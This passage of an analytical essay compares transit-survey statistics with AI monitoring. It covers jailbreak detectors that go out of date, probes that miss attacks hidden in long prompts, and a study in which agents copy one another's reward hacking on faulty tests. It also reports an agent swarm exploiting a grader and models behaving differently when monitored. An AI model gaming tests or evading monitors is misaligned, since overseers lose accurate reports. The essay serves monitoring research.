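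Temporary measures need less evidence than referrals because their mistakes do less damage. If wrongly blocking one answer is a hundred-thousandth as bad as the harm that blocking would prevent, the referral formula, with *W* as the harm of a wrong block, gives a probability threshold for blocking of about 1 in 100,000. OpenAI is adding further steps between a blocked answer and a police report. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July, parents whose account is linked to a teenager's also receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

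The main argument against acting early is that, with ordinary traffic, even a small chance of error can interrupt thousands of harmless users every day. The interruption is serious for some of them, such as a security engineer who loses access during a real attack or a distressed person whose conversation suddenly ends. A suspension pending review can also last a long time if the review queue is long.

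Early action can also destroy evidence. If a monitor had halted Anthropic's internal research model at its first contact with a real system, the company would have prevented a break-in but would not have learned that the model would later stop on its own. Companies can recover some of this evidence by rerunning the situation in a sealed environment. They cannot do this with people, and a banned user may go elsewhere. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the account it had flagged, and the attacker continued on another that the company had not connected to it.

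OpenAI lets banned users appeal, so some of its mistakes get a second review. Appeals are a biased sample of bans, since some innocent users won't appeal and some guilty ones will. They also reveal only wrongful bans, because nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag.

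## Behaviour that changes, spreads or reacts to being watched

A planet transits whether or not anyone watches, its orbit barely changes during a survey, and its transits don't cause transits around other stars. Astronomers rely on these facts when they add up dips, apply measured error rates and treat each star as a separate case, but none of the equivalent assumptions holds reliably for AI traffic.

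### Events that happen once

Kepler's search ignored any signal with fewer than three dips. TESS usually observes a field for only 27 days, so a planet on a longer orbit may transit just once in that time. *Long-period transiting exoplanets* (Ulmer-Moll, Akinsanmi and Müller, 2026) cites a prediction that TESS's first two years of data contain nearly 1,100 detectable single transits.

A single dip gives astronomers much less to test. They can't compare odd and even dips, check that all the dips are equally strong, or match the period with that of a known binary. Rearranging the data no longer produces a planet-free control either, because a single dip survives the rearrangement. Astronomers can only estimate the period from the length of the dip, since planets on wider orbits move more slowly. For a circular orbit,

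*P* = (*T* / 13 hours)³ × *ρ* / (1 − *b*²)^(3/2) years

where *T* is the duration of the transit, *ρ* is the star's density relative to the Sun's and *b* is the impact parameter. A 10% error in the duration changes the period by about 30%. A 13-hour transit of a Sun-like star implies a period of one year if the planet crosses the centre of the star, but 2.7 years if *b* is 0.7. *Orbital Periods and Equilibrium Temperatures from Single TESS Transits* (2026) uses a neural network for the same task, and describes the results as good enough to decide which candidates deserve follow-up but not to schedule it.

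Surveys therefore set single transits apart. Lafarga and colleagues list theirs separately from their vetted candidates, and Feliz and colleagues never link two single transits, because a single transit doesn't reveal an orbital period. To find the period, observers with the Next Generation Transit Survey, a group of ground-based telescopes, watch such a star every possible night until it dims again. *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026) reports that follow-up campaigns have confirmed several tens of giant planets that TESS first saw as single transits.

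Even two dips may not be enough to determine a planet's period. If TESS sees them 700 days apart, the period could be 700 days or that figure divided by any whole number, such as 350 or 233 days. That leaves 35 possible periods of at least 20 days. Ulmer-Moll and colleagues report an average of 38 possible periods in simulations. Sometimes the archive already contains the missing dip. Pagés Navarrete (2026), in *Are habitable-zone TESS Objects of Interest really there?*, searched all public TESS data for 187 candidates that the catalogue listed with a very long period or none. The search yielded 28 periods from additional dips and eight more by ruling out the alternatives. These corrections matter because only about two of the 28 candidates whose listed periods put them in the habitable zone probably belong there.

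An AI monitor may also detect a harmful act only once, and waiting for a second would allow more harm. But one record can contain far more evidence than one dip in a star's light. If a log shows that an agent deleted a live database, reviewers don't need a second deletion to confirm the first. Repetition matters more for judging whether the agent has a lasting fault. Rerunning the situation can answer this for common faults but not for rare ones. If an agent deletes the database in one of every 10,000 runs, 1,000 reruns have about a 10% chance of showing another deletion, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 reruns.

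Retained logs are the closest equivalent to a telescope archive. A company that discovers a new kind of misbehaviour can search its old logs for earlier cases, as Anthropic did with 481 million transcripts, but it will find only those it recorded and kept. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months, so deleting logs after 30 days would have erased the evidence. Those logs came from Anthropic's own tests. Keeping users' conversations for years would expose private information, which telescope archives don't contain.

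### Error rates that go out of date

Telescopes and their software also change. Kepler's detections changed so much between its last two catalogues that Thompson and colleagues had to revise most of the Robovetter's tests and retune it on simulated planets and false alarms. After its second year, TESS began taking full-frame images every ten minutes instead of every 30. Astronomers therefore rerun their controls on each new dataset. Transits still follow the same geometry, so an artificial planet designed for an old dataset remains realistic in a new one.

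In AI monitoring, the harmful events change too. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023, then tested it on the following months. Over nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose 27-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. This would barely affect an estimate of how many attacks there were, because completeness fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%.

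Retraining the jailbreak detector every week on its own labels reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-flag rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label every prompt, because most jailbreaks changed slowly. It failed on completely new kinds, probably because the detector labelled them as harmless and was then trained on those wrong labels. A separate check that looked at how models responded to prompts, not only at their wording, caught some of the new kinds but missed more attacks overall. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and attackers who do know could make it go out of date sooner.

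A change in the product can have a larger and more sudden effect. One probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attack requests but 88% of attack requests in very long prompts. It wrongly flagged almost none of the ordinary coding requests of either length. If a company using this probe began to accept much longer prompts, it could not tell from the number of flags that the probe was missing more attacks. Training the probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

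Companies also replace the model they are monitoring. The OpenAI study of ChatGPT traffic by Williams and colleagues covered four successive models in about eight months, so an error rate measured on one of them would have been current for only about two months. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, Google and OpenAI have also found recent models harder to monitor than earlier ones. A monitor's completeness measured on one model may therefore overstate its completeness on the next.

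Planting test cases regularly can reveal a decline in the monitor's performance. If a company plants 100 a week and the miss rate has risen to 5.5%, the monitor has less than a 1% chance of catching them all. But planted attacks go out of date, unlike artificial planets. A monitor may keep catching the same 100 jailbreaks every week after real attackers have moved on to others.

### How cheating spreads between agents

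Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

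Some agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted the code. The table combines results from several experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
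| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Cheating could also begin without an example. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

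Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

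Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may explain only part of this difference if neighbours had the same problem, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt another. The team experiments are stronger evidence of copying because they changed only what the agents could see.

The cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of those that began with an empty record.

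All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident that suggests both can happen, in which OpenAI agents used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because agents probably found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

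### Error bars for related cases

When agents copy one another, a count of 100 cases contains less information than 100 independent cases would. If *n* agents work in groups of *m*, and *q* is the correlation between the behaviour of two agents in the same group,

effective number of agents = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *q*)

Suppose a company tests 2,560 agents in ten networks of 256, with a correlation of 0.1 between agents in the same network. The effective number of agents is 97, so the error bars are about five times as wide as they would be if the agents were independent. Adding agents to the same ten networks would never raise the effective number above 100, so the company would need to test more networks to get past that limit.

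Astronomers make a similar correction for noise that affects neighbouring measurements together. To calculate the uncertainty in a signal's depth, Kunimoto and colleagues use

√(*w*²/*n* + *r*²/*N*)

where *w* is the independent noise in each measurement, *n* the number of measurements during the dips, *r* the correlated noise and *N* the number of dips. With 100 measurements over four dips, independent noise of 100 parts per million and correlated noise of 30, the uncertainty is 18 parts per million. Ignoring the correlation would give 10. About 70% of the stars in their sample had some correlated noise.

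When calculating an error bar, a company should count separate outbreaks rather than individual agents. Otherwise, one cheat that spreads through a single network could look like strong evidence that cheating is common everywhere.

### Catching the first case

Spread also makes early cases more important. If each case leads to *R* further cases on average, and *R* is below 1, one original case produces a total of

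1 / (1 − *R*)

cases, including itself. That is two cases when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9. Stopping the first case in a chain of ten prevents nine others, while stopping the last prevents none. Reviewers who rank flags by expected harm should therefore include the harm from likely copies.

There may be little time to stop unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which a swarm of agents worked on mathematical problems. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, an exploit of the automatic grader spread through their shared library, and agents used it to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents warned others, complained or otherwise resisted, but they could not stop it. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents gives its verdict within 30 minutes of a session's end, which would have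 been too late here.

A chain of copies gives a monitor more chances to detect the behaviour. A monitor that catches 40% of cases would have a probability above 99% of catching at least one of ten copies if its misses were independent, but only 40% if it always caught either all ten or none. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a monitor that misses one version might still catch another, though only after the cheating has spread.

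Cheating can also spread after a cheat is caught, if other agents can still see it. In Vaid's experiments, a third of agents cheated after seeing an earlier cheat, even though a reviewer had nearly always rejected it. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards, so Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

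### Grouping related flags

Transit surveys also get clusters of false alarms with a common cause. Pagés Navarrete noticed that four candidates around different stars had dips within three hours of one another. If dips occurred at random times, we would expect about 0.001 such groups in the sample. But the candidates came from searches of the same data, so Pagés Navarrete treated the coincidence as suspicious but not conclusive.

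To find the cause, Pagés Navarrete examined 3,995 other stars on the same two detectors. In the uncorrected data, 45% of them dimmed at the same time, compared with a typical 8%. The dips therefore came from a disturbance across the camera, and Pagés Navarrete excluded all four candidates. Another group, of three candidates, seemed to be a coincidence.

The same check could work for AI flags, though this is an inference. When similar flags suddenly increase, a company could look at the monitor's scores for unrelated traffic from the same hours. If those have risen too, the monitor or its software has probably changed. If scores have risen only among agents that share a record, either the agents are copying one another or they all received the same bad instruction. The order of events can help show which happened, because an agent can copy a cheat only after seeing it. Reviewers could then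 investigate the group once instead of judging every flag separately.

This grouping depends on knowing which agents saw what. A company can log its own shared records, but agents that exchange messages through an outside website may not leave a complete trail. Flags on these agents could then look unrelated, and the company would again overestimate how many independent cases it had.

### Reaction to monitoring

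AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, and 凤凰网 reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Testing models more often cannot fully correct for this, because a test is also a form of monitoring and its results may not apply when the models are not being tested.
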